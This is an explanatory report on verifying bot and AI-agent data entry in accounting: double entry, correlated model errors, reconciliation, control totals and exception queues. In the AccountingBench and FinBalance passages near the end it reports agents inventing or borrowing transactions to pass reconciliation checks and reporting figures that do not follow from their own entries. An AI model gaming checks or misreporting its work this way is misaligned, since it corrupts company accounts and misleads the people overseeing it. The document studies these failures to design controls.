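Double entry can also make data look error-free when they are not. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* reports that double entry exposed errors in between 0.02 and 2.12 percent of values at four sites, and that the final error rate after correction was zero. That rate includes only known disagreements, so it leaves out any errors where both keyers typed the same wrong value.

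### What happens when errors are shared

Suppose two keyers each get 1 percent of fields wrong, independently of each other. Both will be wrong on one field in 10,000. If their wrong values match one time in ten, one field in 100,000 will pass with an error.

Now suppose that each keyer gets 1 percent of fields wrong and that half of those errors are shared, perhaps because both keyers read a smudged 3 as an 8. Then 0.5 percent of fields, or one in 200, have the same error in both entries, and the comparison passes them. In general, the share of all fields that pass with an error is the first keyer's error rate multiplied by the fraction of those errors that the second keyer repeats exactly.

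For the invented company's 1,000 invoices a day, with four fields each, this gives:

| Out of 4,000 fields a day | Independent errors | Half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fields per keyer | 40 | 40 |
| Disagreements for a third person to settle | about 80 | about 40 |
| Wrong fields that pass | 0.04 | 20 |

The log shows half as many disagreements in the second case. A manager might take that as a sign of better work, although 500 times as many errors are getting through.

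### A second run or a second model

The obvious way to copy double entry with agents is to run the same agent twice. The equivalent works well with people: *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry*, a paper on drug trials against intestinal worms, cites earlier work in which double entry was superior even when one person typed everything twice. This makes sense if most human errors are typing slips, which rarely happen twice in the same place.

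Language models repeat many of their errors when asked the same question again. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models trivia and science questions, then collected 15 more answers to each question a model got wrong. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between answers, but errors repeated every time were about as common or slightly more common. As models improve, running a model a second time may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

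Jin and colleagues ran the model on each invoice five times and found that agreement between the runs was no better a guide to correctness than the model's stated confidence. Kumar found that agreement between five runs scored 0.74, slightly above the 0.69 for stated confidence.

Kumar got better results by prompting the same model in two different ways. The first was to request each field by name, which can lead the model to invent a value for a field that isn't there. The second was to have the model scan the page and list what it found, which risks missing faint or obscure entries. Adding the second reading to the scoring program cut errors among accepted values by about a third, averaged over all possible thresholds.

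A different model is probably a better second keyer than the same model used again, but how much better depends heavily on the test. Tan and colleagues found that, of the questions on which one Qwen model repeated an error, a Llama model repeated the same error on only 9.6 percent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on one set of questions (33 percent expected by chance) and 42 percent on another (13 percent expected by chance). More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

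Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right more than 90 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. By a standard formula, three judges with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges (3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56)). With error rates near 8 percent, when one judge was wrong, any given other judge was also wrong roughly 60 percent of the time.

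With only two options, judges who are both wrong must agree, so this figure is probably too high for typing an amount. But the likely mistakes on an invoice are the few other figures printed on it, which makes the task somewhat like multiple choice. If a second model repeated between 10 and 60 percent of the first one's errors, a 1 percent error rate would leave between 4 and 24 wrong fields a day in the table above, well below 40 but far above 0.04.

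Taking a vote among several models does not necessarily improve accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. Estimates of how much models overlap can vary with the grading method. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compares models from six laboratories on 41 questions, and the correlation between their results was 0.43 under one grading method and 0.21 under another.

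It seems better to choose a second keyer that differs from the first. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models write by how poorly their texts compress together. Beyond what chance would produce, the pairs that differed most shared about half as many wrong answers as the pairs that differed least. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight ones (models anyone can download). But the small models were wrong about a third of the time, so a firm using one as a second keyer would have to pay people to settle many false disagreements.

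The second keyer can be a fixed script instead of a language model. For *The American Medical Directory Panel*, Dahl, Li and colleagues (2026) transcribed old directories of physicians with both a language model and a fixed script written by coding agents. For the 1921 edition, the script missed 2.55 percent of the records that human double entry had found, and the model missed 5.87 percent. The combined version missed 1.72 percent, compared with the roughly 0.15 percent expected if their misses had been independent. Some of those may be mistakes in the human version, whose error rate is unknown. Both methods also used the same character-recognition output, so an error there could affect both.

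Two readers can also share a less visible source of error, such as a mistaken definition or an ambiguous instruction. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a satellite catalogue whose publishers calculated each figure in two ways, with different programming languages and data structures. The two calculations agreed on seven published counts, but three were wrong, one by a factor of more than four, because both programs had imported the same mistaken definition of the catalogue's status codes. A firm that gives two agents the same prompt takes the same risk. If the prompt tells them to enter "the total" and Harlow Paper prints its net total in bold, both may well enter £1,070.42, and only somebody who checks the invoice and knows which total the firm wants will find the error.

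## Reconciling records between systems

Reconciliation means comparing two systems' records of the same events and explaining every difference. In the invented day, the company can use it to find the invoice that never posted.

Suppose the company's suppliers upload invoices to an online portal. The portal gives each invoice a reference number and stores the supplier, date and amount. The bot copies the reference number into the ledger, so the company has two records of each invoice, linked by that number.

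### Choosing what to compare

The two counts have to cover the same period. If the company counts invoices by upload date in the portal and by posting date in the ledger, an invoice uploaded at 23:55 and posted at 00:05 will look missing from the ledger on one day and surplus on the next.

The records being compared also have to cover the same invoices. The company starts with the 950 that the bot reported complete. The other 50 went to people, who may post some by hand the same afternoon, so the company leaves those manual entries out. It should still check whether the bot made any entries under those 50 reference numbers, because if the bot froze just after posting an invoice, a clerk who posts it again will create a duplicate. This didn't happen on the invented day.

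If a supplier forgets to upload an invoice, neither system has it, so comparing the two won't show that it's missing. The company would have to compare its ledger with a statement from the supplier listing what the supplier thinks it is owed.

### Control totals

A control total is a count or sum that a company computes on both sides of a transfer to see whether anything was lost, added or altered. For the invented day, the totals might look like this:

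| | Portal | Ledger | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of invoices | 950 | 951 | +1 |
| Total amount | £1,187,500.00 | £1,187,539.00 | +£39.00 |

The £39 difference comes from four errors, although the figures could suggest a single extra invoice for that amount. Two duplicates, for £640 and £310, added £950 to the ledger. The missing invoice took off £875, and entering the Harlow Paper invoice as £1,248.50 instead of £1,284.50 took off another £36. The totals would have agreed if the missing invoice had been for £914, and the counts would have agreed if there had been only one duplicate.

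The invoice with the wrong supplier and the one with the wrong cost code don't affect either total. A company can catch the wrong supplier by adding up the supplier numbers in each system and comparing the sums. Auditors call this sum a hash total. It has no meaning in itself, but it changes if an invoice moves from one supplier to another.

Control totals are still worth computing because they take almost no effort. If they disagree, something is certainly wrong, though the company learns much less when they agree.

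### Matching record by record

The company matches invoices by reference number to find out which ones are wrong. In the invented day, 949 numbers appear in both the portal and the ledger, and two of those appear twice in the ledger. One other number appears only in the portal. Matching therefore identifies the two duplicates and the missing invoice, which had partly cancelled each other out in the totals.

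The company then compares the other fields within each matched pair:

| Silent error | What the company sees |
|---|---|
| Two invoices posted twice | Two reference numbers each appear twice in the ledger |
| One invoice never posted | One reference number appears only in the portal |
| Wrong amount | £1,284.50 in the portal, £1,248.50 in the ledger |
| Wrong supplier | Different suppliers under the same reference number |
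| Wrong cost code | Nothing, because the supplier's invoice has no cost code |

So reconciliation finds five of the six. It can't check the cost code, because the code is the company's own label and exists only in the ledger.

This works well because each reference number is unique. Suppliers' invoice numbers would be a worse key, since two suppliers can both issue an invoice 1001. Combining the supplier with the invoice number avoids the clash, but an invoice recorded under the wrong supplier then shows up as one missing record and one unexpected record, and somebody has to notice that they are the same invoice.

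Sometimes the records share no usable key, for example because a bank cut off the payment reference or the customer left it out. The company then has to match on amount, date and the other party's name, usually with some tolerance. It might accept a pair if the names agree, the dates are within five days and the amounts are within five pence.

The order of the matching rules matters because a loose rule that runs first can pair a record with a near match and leave the exact match unpaired. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) grades language models' bookkeeping with rules that run from strict to loose. Its program first pairs entries whose accounts, amount and supporting documents all match. It then allows the documents to differ, then the amount, then the account. Entries it cannot pair count as missing on one side or extra on the other.

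One record can also correspond to several. A customer may settle three invoices with a single payment, or a company may split one invoice between two budgets. One task in *DecisionPivot* (2026), a test of language models' decisions, asks the model to find the entry in one ledger that doesn't reconcile with another. Harder versions add split lines, fees, batched payments and date tolerances.

Allowing a payment to match a combination of invoices makes false matches much more likely. Twenty open invoices can form more than a million combinations. If their amounts are spread evenly up to £5,000, about 130 of those combinations will come within £1 of a £25,000 payment by coincidence. There is a roughly even chance that at least one will match the payment to the penny. A sensible rule would therefore consider only invoices involving the same party and preferably require a note from the payer listing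 the invoices covered.

### Explaining what is left

Matching produces a list of differences, and somebody still has to find out what caused each one. Most come from timing, errors, missing records or duplicates.

A timing difference occurs when one system has a record that the other will receive later. The company doesn't need to correct it, but should set a date by which it should disappear. If the difference is still there a month later, it probably wasn't a timing difference. When there is an error, the company uses the source document to correct the ledger, posting a missing record or reversing a duplicate.

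Whoever clears a difference should record the reason and the evidence for it. For the £36 error on the Harlow invoice, "digits swapped, corrected from the invoice" is an adequate record and "rounding" is not, because another person can open the invoice and check the swapped digits. If nobody can explain a difference, it should stay on the list.

### Bank reconciliation

The most familiar use of this procedure compares a company's own record of its cash with its bank statement. The two balances rarely agree, even when nobody has made a mistake:

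| Bank side | | Ledger side | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance on the statement | £52,310 | Balance in the ledger | £49,085 |
| Payments the bank has not yet processed | −£4,150 | Bank fee not yet in the ledger | −£25 |
| Deposit not yet on the statement | +£900 | | |
| Adjusted balance | £49,060 | Adjusted balance | £49,060 |

The payments and the deposit are timing differences, which should clear on the next statement. The fee needs a new entry in the ledger.

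A bank statement is good evidence of what the company paid because the company didn't write it, but it doesn't show what the company should have paid. If the company pays both copies of a duplicate invoice, the ledger and the bank statement both show two payments, so they match. They would also match if human approvers let a wrong payment through, or if the company underpaid Harlow Paper by £36. The company might not discover the underpayment until Harlow complained.

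### The three-way match

Companies can catch many of these mistakes before paying by comparing the invoice with the purchase order and the record of what arrived, a check called a three-way match.

Suppose the company ordered 26 cartons of paper from Harlow at £41.17 each, and the warehouse counted 26 on arrival. The invoice should show £1,070.42 before tax, and it does. If the warehouse had received only 24 cartons, the goods would be worth £988.08, and the company would hold the invoice until someone had resolved the £82.34 difference.

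The match is useful because a buyer, a warehouse clerk and the supplier each produced one of the records, and they are unlikely to make the same mistake. It also catches several of the silent errors. The order names the supplier, so the match can catch an invoice posted to the wrong one. If the bot posts the Harlow invoice twice, the second posting has no unbilled cartons left to match. The match might even catch the sixth error, because buyers often put a cost code on the order that the company can compare with the code in the ledger.

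Some expenses, such as rent and electricity, usually have no order or receipt to match against the invoice. An agent could also make the match less reliable by reading all three documents itself. If it misreads the order and the invoice in the same way, the company loses much of the benefit of having separate records.

### Why records can match and still be wrong

In the invented day, reconciliation caught the wrong amount because the portal had the right one. Comparing the ledger with the bot's work queue would miss a value that was already wrong in the queue, since the two records would match. Reading a saved record back has the same weakness. A company can easily compare against the queue by accident because it is often the most convenient list available.

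Tolerances can hide errors too. The £36 error is 2.8 percent of the Harlow invoice, so a 2 percent tolerance would flag it and a 3 percent tolerance wouldn't. Small errors can also add up when a bot repeats them. A bot that drops the pence from every amount loses about 50p an invoice. With a £1 tolerance, every invoice would match, and at 950 invoices a day the ledger would be wrong by nearly £120,000 a year. The control total would reveal the loss that matching missed, because it would be off by about £475 every day.

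Rounding also makes errors harder for language models to detect. *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) tested models on the financial statements of large American companies, some with one figure altered. The best-calibrated model found every altered statement when the figures were exact but only 79 percent when they were rounded, as they are in most published accounts. It raised no false alarms in either case.

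Another limit of reconciliation is delay. At six silent errors a day, a company that reconciles once a month will have about 126 of them by the time it checks, and it may have paid many of the invoices. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026), published by COSO, a joint body of five accounting and auditing associations, gives an illustrative case in which a supplier switches from monthly to quarterly billing. An AI system that estimates unbilled costs doesn't account for the switch and stops recording those costs. The company finds the error at the end of the month, but the late discovery holds up the accounts and contributes to an adjustment the following month.

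Daily reconciliation takes little work with a bot, since the matching is as repetitive as the data entry. Fixed code can match 950 reference numbers in seconds. If both systems can export their records every night, there is little reason to wait until the end of the month.

### When an agent tries to make the numbers agree

A scripted bot can't invent an invoice to remove a difference between records unless its builder wrote a step for doing so. An agent given a goal such as "reconcile the accounts" can choose how to reach it, including by making up an entry.

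In 2025, the New York company Penrose published AccountingBench. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* describes it as a test of whether popular models could close the books of a real business, that is, complete its accounts for each period. The models had to pass reconciliation checks before moving on, and they passed consistently even when they were badly confused. According to Penrose, as quoted by readers in a Hacker News discussion reproduced on frontpage, models could get through by "inventing false transactions or pulling in unrelated ones", even though Penrose had explicitly told them not to.

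The second trick is the coincidence problem from one-to-many matching, in which unrelated invoices happen to add up to the payment, but here an agent is actively looking for such invoices. If it has to explain a £25,000 payment, it has a good chance of finding invoices that total that amount, whether or not the payment was for them.

AccountingBench covered one company and models from mid-2025, so it can't show how often current agents would do this, but it does show that a reconciliation check can stop measuring accuracy once the agent has to pass it to continue. One commenter in the same discussion suggested that if a requirement is easy to check automatically, the AI can keep generating answers until one passes. That works if only correct answers can pass, but a huge number of wrong answers can also pass a reconciliation that compares totals.

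People also do this. Bookkeepers call an entry that exists only to make two totals agree a "plug", so the temptation didn't begin with language models. Another commenter thought the practice was really common, though an anonymous comment is weak evidence of that.

Tumpati and colleagues tested something close to this by giving models sets of invoices, bank statements, contracts and other documents for invented businesses. The models had to write journal entries, which record each transaction by naming the accounts it affects, and then produce a balance sheet, which lists what the business owns and owes. In some sets, two documents contradicted each other. For example, the amount of a bank transfer might differ between the account it left and the account it reached. The correct response was then to report the contradiction instead of producing a balance sheet.

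In one experiment, a program recalculated the balance sheet from a language model's own entries. If the result differed from the model's reported balance sheet, the program gave the model the size of the difference in each section, such as current assets, without revealing the correct figures, and let it revise its answer once. After this feedback, the share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points for each of three models, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 3 235B and Claude Haiku 4.5.

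The models also became worse at reporting contradictions. On the 23 contradictory sets in this experiment, Gemini's detection rate fell by 13 percentage points, Qwen's by 17 and Claude Haiku's by 52, a net loss of about 3, 4 and 12 sets. Gemini's fall was not statistically significant. Tumpati and colleagues think that showing a model the differences led it to reconcile the figures when it should have questioned the documents. A second round of feedback improved Gemini's balance sheets slightly more but left its detection rate 22 points below where it started.

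The numbers are small and the models are not the strongest of late 2026, but the result is consistent with AccountingBench and suggests that companies should consider what feedback they give an agent. An agent told that "the ledger is £39 too high" knows how large an entry would make the discrepancy disappear. If it is told instead that "invoice 417 is in the portal but not in the ledger", only that invoice will fix the discrepancy. Tumpati and colleagues tested only feedback on totals. Feedback on individual records seems likely to help, but whether it avoids the problem is an open question.

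Hiding the reconciliation from the agent altogether would remove the incentive to game it, but the agent could then no longer use it to correct mistakes. In 45 cases, Gemini's entries were right but its reported balance sheet was wrong. One round of feedback fixed 84 percent of these, while generating three answers and having the program choose the best one fixed only 29 percent. A company could show the agent its daily differences but hide another comparison, such as the one with suppliers' statements.

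### Balance sheets that didn't follow from their entries

The main experiment in *FinBalance* gives another reason not to rely on an agent's own account of its work. Tumpati and colleagues used 480 sets of documents without contradictions, and scored both the balance sheet the model reported and the one their program built from the model's entries.

| Model | Reported balance sheet correct | Balance sheet rebuilt from entries correct | Entries written, as a share of those expected |
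|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 46.3% | 91% |
| Grok-4.3 | 31.0% | 35.0% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 54.8% | 94% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7% | 47.3% | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 29.2% | 53% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3% | 30.2% | 94% |

For four of the six models, the balance sheet rebuilt from the model's entries was right far more often than the one the model reported. DeepSeek Chat's entries led to a correct balance sheet nearly half the time, but it reported a correct one only about one time in 15. These models had written reasonable entries and then added them up wrongly. GPT-5 didn't have this problem. Grok-4.3 mostly avoided it, but it left out more than half of the expected entries, so its totals often agreed with an incomplete set of records.

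A company should have ordinary software calculate control totals from the records the agent saved, and never use a total the agent reports. The software calculation takes almost no time and doesn't rely on the agent's arithmetic.

Even when Gemini wrote an entry with the right accounts and amount, it cited the wrong supporting documents 52 percent of the time. Matching on the document's reference number would catch these errors, which matching only on amount would miss. Stronger instructions to cite the right documents reduced the error rate by only 1.4 percentage points, while removing the irrelevant documents reduced it by 26. The models seem to have had more trouble telling similar documents apart than following instructions.

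The six models were also uneven at spotting contradictions. Overall, they identified 98 percent of bank statements whose closing balance conflicted with the transactions listed and 68 percent of cases where two documents used the same reference for incompatible transactions. They identified only 60 percent of invoices whose subtotal, tax and total didn't add up, although a short script would find them all.

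### Newer models on reconciliation

In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models on harder work. Accountants wrote 160 tasks, 61 of them reconciliations, set in ten invented companies. The models read files and operated accounting software through typed commands rather than through screens. Claude Fable 5 did best on the reconciliations, meeting 59.4 percent of the marking criteria on average. Across all tasks, no model got more than 2.6 percent completely right in all eight attempts.

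These scores probably understate how well the models would do on routine work. The test's designers chose companies whose tasks three earlier models had done badly on, and matching 950 invoices is much easier than most of the test's tasks. The types of failure may be more useful than the scores. Experts helped classify 74 failures by the three best models, and none came from misusing a tool. Most were reasoning failures, often after the model had found the right documents.

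In a task closely resembling the problem of the wrong cost code, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had to reconcile a law firm's list of advances with its main ledger. Advances are costs that the firm pays for a client and expects to get back, and it keeps them in a separate account. Both records showed $0.00, and the model reported that they agreed and that the ledger needed no correction. But both were missing $23,500 in fees for contract lawyers that belonged in the advances account but had been recorded as ordinary expenses. The model had found the bills but had not opened the document that explained how to treat them.

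A model can also find a discrepancy and still get the final record wrong. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* describes models that identified a discrepancy early on and then left it out of the final journal entry or contradicted it. In another case, Claude Fable 5 released a restricted $15,000 donation because it mistook a programme director's report for the donor's written permission.

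The best overall score has risen from 56.4 percent in July to 71.5 percent on the current leaderboard, Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*. Some of the increase could come from changes in method, because Mercor now uses 100 tasks and averages four runs instead of three. Mercor still concludes that agents can't reliably close the books, because even the best ones fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try. Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first on Artificial Analysis' *Finance & Accounting Index* with 59 points and GPT-6 Astra second with 57, but the index combines business knowledge, reasoning and office tasks, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the models reconcile records.

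A model used only as the checker can raise too many false alarms. With a prompt that listed the relationships to check, nine of the 14 model runs in Panda's study raised false alarms on 95 to 100 percent of the correct financial statements, while one run raised none. A company that picked the wrong model or prompt would have to investigate nearly every statement, and its staff would soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

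### Who may clear a difference

Whoever did the work is often best placed to explain a difference between records. An agent may have a log of every screen it visited, and it can look into a missing invoice at any hour for a few pence. These are good reasons to let it investigate, but not to let it decide that the matter is closed.

An agent reviewing a difference may well repeat the mistake that caused it, just as it may when reading back its own entry. Instructions to finish the reconciliation may also give the agent an incentive to make the difference disappear. In AccountingBench, telling models not to invent transactions didn't stop them. Removing an agent's permission to approve its own entries is more dependable than adding another instruction to the prompt.

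Accountants have long applied the same principle to people by giving bookkeeping and reconciliation to different staff. COSO extends part of this to AI, recommending that people who can configure a reconciliation system should not also review its results, and that companies should periodically redo reconciliations by hand. It also distinguishes a manager who approves matches by looking only at the AI's output from one who redoes some or all of them. Only the second manager would have much chance of noticing a false match.

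COSO gives an example of automatic clearing in which an agent posts a match if its confidence is above a tested threshold and no policy exception applies, and sends everything else to people. The weak point is the confidence score, since Jin and colleagues found that language models' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether the values they had extracted were right. It would be safer to use a fixed rule that matches records when the reference number, supplier and amount all agree exactly, which a script can check without a language model.

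In the hypothetical day, such a script would match everything except five invoices. An agent could look up each of the five, attach the source document and suggest a correction. A person would then approve or reject it, which might take a quarter of an hour. The agent could not mark a difference as cleared, widen a tolerance or post an entry without a document from outside the ledger. A second agent could approve the corrections more cheaply, but it would be a weaker check than a person who opens the invoice, because leading models share many of their errors.

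The cost argument is stronger when thousands of records don't match, as can happen when bank payments arrive without references. Paying people to look at every one may not be worth it. Letting the agent go ahead makes most sense for timing differences, because the bank will soon provide independent evidence. The agent could provisionally label a £4,150 payment as "not yet processed". If the payment isn't on the next statement, the script would reopen the difference and send it to a person.

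## Exception queues and retries

On the invented day, the bot failed to complete 65 of its 1,000 invoices on the first attempt. These failures raised an alarm, so the company knew which invoices had failed before reconciliation. It still had to decide which ones the bot should retry and which needed a person, and the wrong choice can enter an invoice in the ledger twice.

### A work item's route through the queue

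A small program called a loader reads new invoices from the portal and adds each one to the queue as a work item. A bot takes the next item, and the queue locks it until the bot reports a result. UiPath and Blue Prism use different names for the stages:

| Situation | UiPath | Blue Prism |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a bot | New | Pending, or deferred until a set time |
| A bot is working on it | In Progress | Locked |
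| The bot finished | Successful | Completed |
| The bot stopped with an error | Failed | Exceptioned |
| The bot is to try again | Retried, with a new item for the next attempt | A new line with a higher attempt number |
| The bot never reported back | Abandoned, after about 24 hours | Locked, until somebody releases it |

An item whose bot never reported a result needs the most care, because nobody knows how far the bot got. In Blue Prism, an operator can unlock such an item by hand, and any running bot can then take it immediately. VanamalaSrinivas (2026) writes in *Introduction to Queue Management in Blue Prism* that the software itself releases the lock after a crash and marks the item as an exception. The two accounts may describe different versions of the software, so a company should check its own version before relying on either.

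### Which failures to retry

By default, UiPath's queues retry only application exceptions. UiPath's *Business Exception Vs Application Exception* explains that a frozen program may recover, but a phone number with a missing digit will fail every time until somebody corrects it. ServiceNow's *Using auto-retry functionality for your failed work items in RPA Hub* gives the same rule.

The bot's builder, not the queue, classifies each kind of failure in the script, and can get it wrong. If the script labels a missing supplier number as an application exception, the bot will retry the invoice several times with no chance of success. If it labels a frozen ledger as a business exception, a person will get an invoice that the bot could have finished.

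UiPath lets a company allow up to 50 retries, but the later ones achieve very little. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, give a formula for repeated searches that also fits retries. Suppose that a fraction *p* of failures are temporary, and that each retry of a temporary failure succeeds with probability *α*. After *k* failed retries, the chance that the next one succeeds is

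*pα*(1 − *α*)^*k* ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *α*)^*k*)

If *p* and *α* are both one half, the chance of success is 25 percent for the first retry, 17 percent for the second, 10 percent for the third and 6 percent for the fourth. The chance falls because each failure makes it more likely that the fault is permanent. Three retries would complete about 15 of the invented day's 35 application exceptions, and 50 retries would complete only about two more. The formula also assumes that retries are independent, but a program that froze a second ago is probably still frozen, so the bot should wait between attempts.

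Some practitioners avoid queue retries. John Carter of Blue Prism, answering a developer named Rudling, wrote that retries make management reports harder to produce. He prefers to postpone the item and add a note that the bot has already tried it once.

### Whether a correct rejection is an exception

Sometimes a bot is right not to finish an item. Suppose ten of the 30 business exceptions are invoices addressed to a sister company. The bot's rules require it to reject them, and nobody needs to do anything else. In *Completing Queue Items*, jgregor4 asked other Blue Prism users whether such an item is complete, because the process did what it should, or an exception, because the item broke a business rule. jgregor4 worried that a long list of business exceptions would hide real faults in the system.

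The users who replied disagreed. Denis Dennehy thought that an item needing human work is an exception, while one that needs nothing more can count as complete, with a tag showing what kind it was. Another user marked every broken rule as an exception but kept out-of-scope cases out of the queue. A third preferred exceptions because they show how clean the incoming data are.

The choice changes the bot's completion rate from 95 to 96 percent without changing any of its work, so a company can't safely compare two bots' rates unless both teams use the same rule. Dennehy's rule seems the most practical, because it limits the exception list to work that somebody has to do. But the tag is essential, because without it the queue would show 960 completed invoices, and anyone comparing that with the ledger would look for ten entries that should not exist.

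### How a retry posts an invoice twice

Retrying an application exception is safe only if the failed attempt left nothing behind. Suppose the ledger program freezes at a bad moment:

1. The bot fills in the Harlow Paper invoice and presses "submit".
2. The ledger saves the entry.
3. The program freezes before it shows the confirmation message.
4. The script waits 30 seconds, finds no message and reports an application exception.
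5. The queue creates a second attempt.
6. A bot posts the invoice again, sees the confirmation and marks the item successful.

The ledger now has two entries for the invoice, but the queue shows one failure followed by one success, which looks like a retry that worked. On the invented day, this happened to two of the 15 invoices that the bot completed on retry.

A bot crash creates the same uncertainty. Priyesh_Shetty, in *Queue Item Stuck in “In Progress” After Bot Crashes*, asked UiPath users what to do with an item when the bot crashes before recording a status. Some replied that the software would retry it automatically, one said it had no such mechanism, and another said the item would become abandoned after 24 hours. Several suggested making the item available again, but none suggested first checking whether the bot had already done the work. One suggestion was to find every item marked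 "In Progress" and postpone it by a millisecond, which turns it back into a new item. If several bots share the queue, this could also release an invoice that another bot is still posting.

A more cautious system would refer items with an unknown outcome to a person. In *Why did this exception occur?*, Praveen_Soni describes four items that got stuck while three bots worked in parallel. The software had marked them as business exceptions with the message "Please verify the outcome in the logs before retrying." Verifying first is sensible, but Praveen_Soni found nothing about the problem in the logs. The ledger is the better place to check because it would contain the entry if one had been made.

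Retry limits can fail too. In *Robot Got Stuck in one transection what will be the possible case*, Raj_Soni reports that a bot that had worked for a year processed a single item 519 times. A damaged spreadsheet made the step that records the status fail. Another user thought this step also advanced the bot to the next item and counted consecutive errors, so the bot never moved on or reached its limit. A retry limit is much safer when the count is kept where the failing program can't affect it.

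### Preventing the second entry

A unique reference prevents duplicate postings only if its uniqueness is enforced in the right place. A queue can refuse a new item whose reference it already contains, as UiPath's *About Queues and Transactions* explains. This stops a loader from adding invoice 417 twice, but a retry can still post it twice because retried items are exempt from the check, according to UiPath's *Managing Queues in Orchestrator*. In *Unexpected Behavior with Retries in Queue when Unique Reference Enforced*, Singh was surprised to find two items with the same reference, and another user reproduced the result. Some exemption is necessary because a retry is by definition a second item for the same invoice.

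The company therefore needs the ledger to reject a second entry with the same portal reference. A rejection probably means that the earlier attempt worked, so the script should compare the saved entry with the invoice. If the script handles the rejection as an ordinary application exception, the bot will keep retrying an invoice that is already in the ledger.

Some old ledgers can't enforce this. With those, the bot can search for the reference before it writes, and post the invoice only if the search finds nothing. But a ledger that has just frozen may take a while to show what it saved, so a search made too soon can miss the entry. Also, if two bots hold the same invoice, both can search before either one writes. The lock normally prevents that, which is another reason not to release locks in bulk.

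It also helps if the bot records "submitting" against the invoice just before it presses "submit". If the next attempt finds that note, the outcome of the earlier attempt is in doubt, and the bot can send the invoice to a person if the search is inconclusive. A note written after the save is much less useful, because the crash that loses the confirmation can also lose the note.

The most thorough defence is to use operations that are safe to repeat (idempotent operations). Setting a supplier's address to 12 Mill Lane twice has the same result as setting it once, but adding an entry for £1,284.50 twice creates a duplicate. If the ledger allows drafts, the bot can open the draft for reference 417, or create it if none exists, then set each field and post it. If the bot tries again, it finds either the same draft or the posted entry. Reconciliation can still catch any remaining duplicates, but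 perhaps only after the company has paid them.

### Sixty a day against fifty

Suppose one person handles the exceptions at eight minutes each. That makes 60 in an eight-hour day, and 50 arrive, so the person has room for ten more. Then an update changes a screen in the ledger, and the bot fails on 400 invoices before anyone notices. The new exceptions still take up 50 of the 60 places each day, so the backlog falls by only ten a day and takes 40 working days to clear. In general,

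days to clear = backlog ÷ (items cleared per day − items arriving per day)

The answer is very sensitive because it depends on a small difference between two larger numbers:

| | Cleared per day | Arriving per day | Days to clear 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Five more exceptions arrive each day | 60 | 55 | 80 |
| An hour a day goes on breaks and meetings | 52.5 | 50 | 160 |
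| Each item takes seven minutes | 68.6 | 50 | about 22 |
| A second person helps | 120 | 50 | about 6 |

The third line is probably closest to an ordinary office. A team that easily keeps up with its daily work can still have almost no capacity to recover.

Once a developer has repaired the script, letting the bot retry all 400 would be quicker. Blue Prism lets an operator force retries on a selection of items, even those that have used up their attempts. Somebody first has to find out whether the bot was failing before or after the save. If the update removed only the confirmation message, all 400 invoices may already be in the ledger, and the retry would post them all again.

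The company can also prevent the backlog. VanamalaSrinivas explains that pausing a queue stops bots from taking new items but lets them finish the ones they have. If a rule had paused the queue after ten identical failures in a row, the person would have had about ten extra exceptions, and the other 390 invoices would have waited for the repaired bot.

### Deciding what to handle first

When 400 invoices are waiting, the order in which staff handle them matters. In *What is your cleanest pattern for triaging queue exceptions*, taylor_brooks listed some options for Blue Prism users: a separate exception queue with deadlines, tags for failures worth retrying, automatic routing to the staff who can correct the data, and either a daily review or immediate attention. The only reply came from somebody who had never seen a separate exception queue and suggested filtering the existing one. Neither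 person offered measurements, so the thread contains little evidence about which option works best.

UiPath processes queue items with deadlines before those without. It sorts the items with deadlines by priority, then by date, so a high-priority invoice due next week goes ahead of a normal one due today. The software can also set deadlines automatically. With a two-hour limit, an item added at 4 pm is due at 6 pm, and a shorter limit can trigger a warning before then. But once one item misses its deadline, the display changes to "Over Capacity" and the software stops predicting how many bots the queue needs.

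These deadlines apply to items waiting for a bot. A supplier is still waiting to be paid whether its invoice is with a bot or a person, so the company should measure the age of an exception from the day the invoice arrived.

An ageing report groups open exceptions by how long they have waited, which can show problems that the total does not. Ten working days after the broken screen, 300 exceptions remain whatever order the person works in. If the person takes the oldest first, none of the 300 has waited more than five days. If the person takes the newest first, all 300 date from the day of the failure, and some suppliers may have stopped delivering. Old exceptions can also build up when people pick out the easy cases.

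Wang and colleagues studied several agents sharing one person's attention and found that no score calculated for each task separately always gives the best order. In the simplest case, though, where every item needs the person and takes equally long, the person should start with the item for which each day of delay does the most harm. For invoices, that probably means those with payment dates coming up soon. Invoices whose outcome is unknown also deserve an early look, because the company might pay them twice.

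### When an agent works around the problem

Exception queues and retries start when a bot stops. If the bot's script says to copy the supplier number and the work item has none, the bot can't continue, and the invoice goes to a person. An agent told to get the invoice into the ledger may instead pick a supplier with a similar name. No exception occurs, so the invoice never enters the queue.

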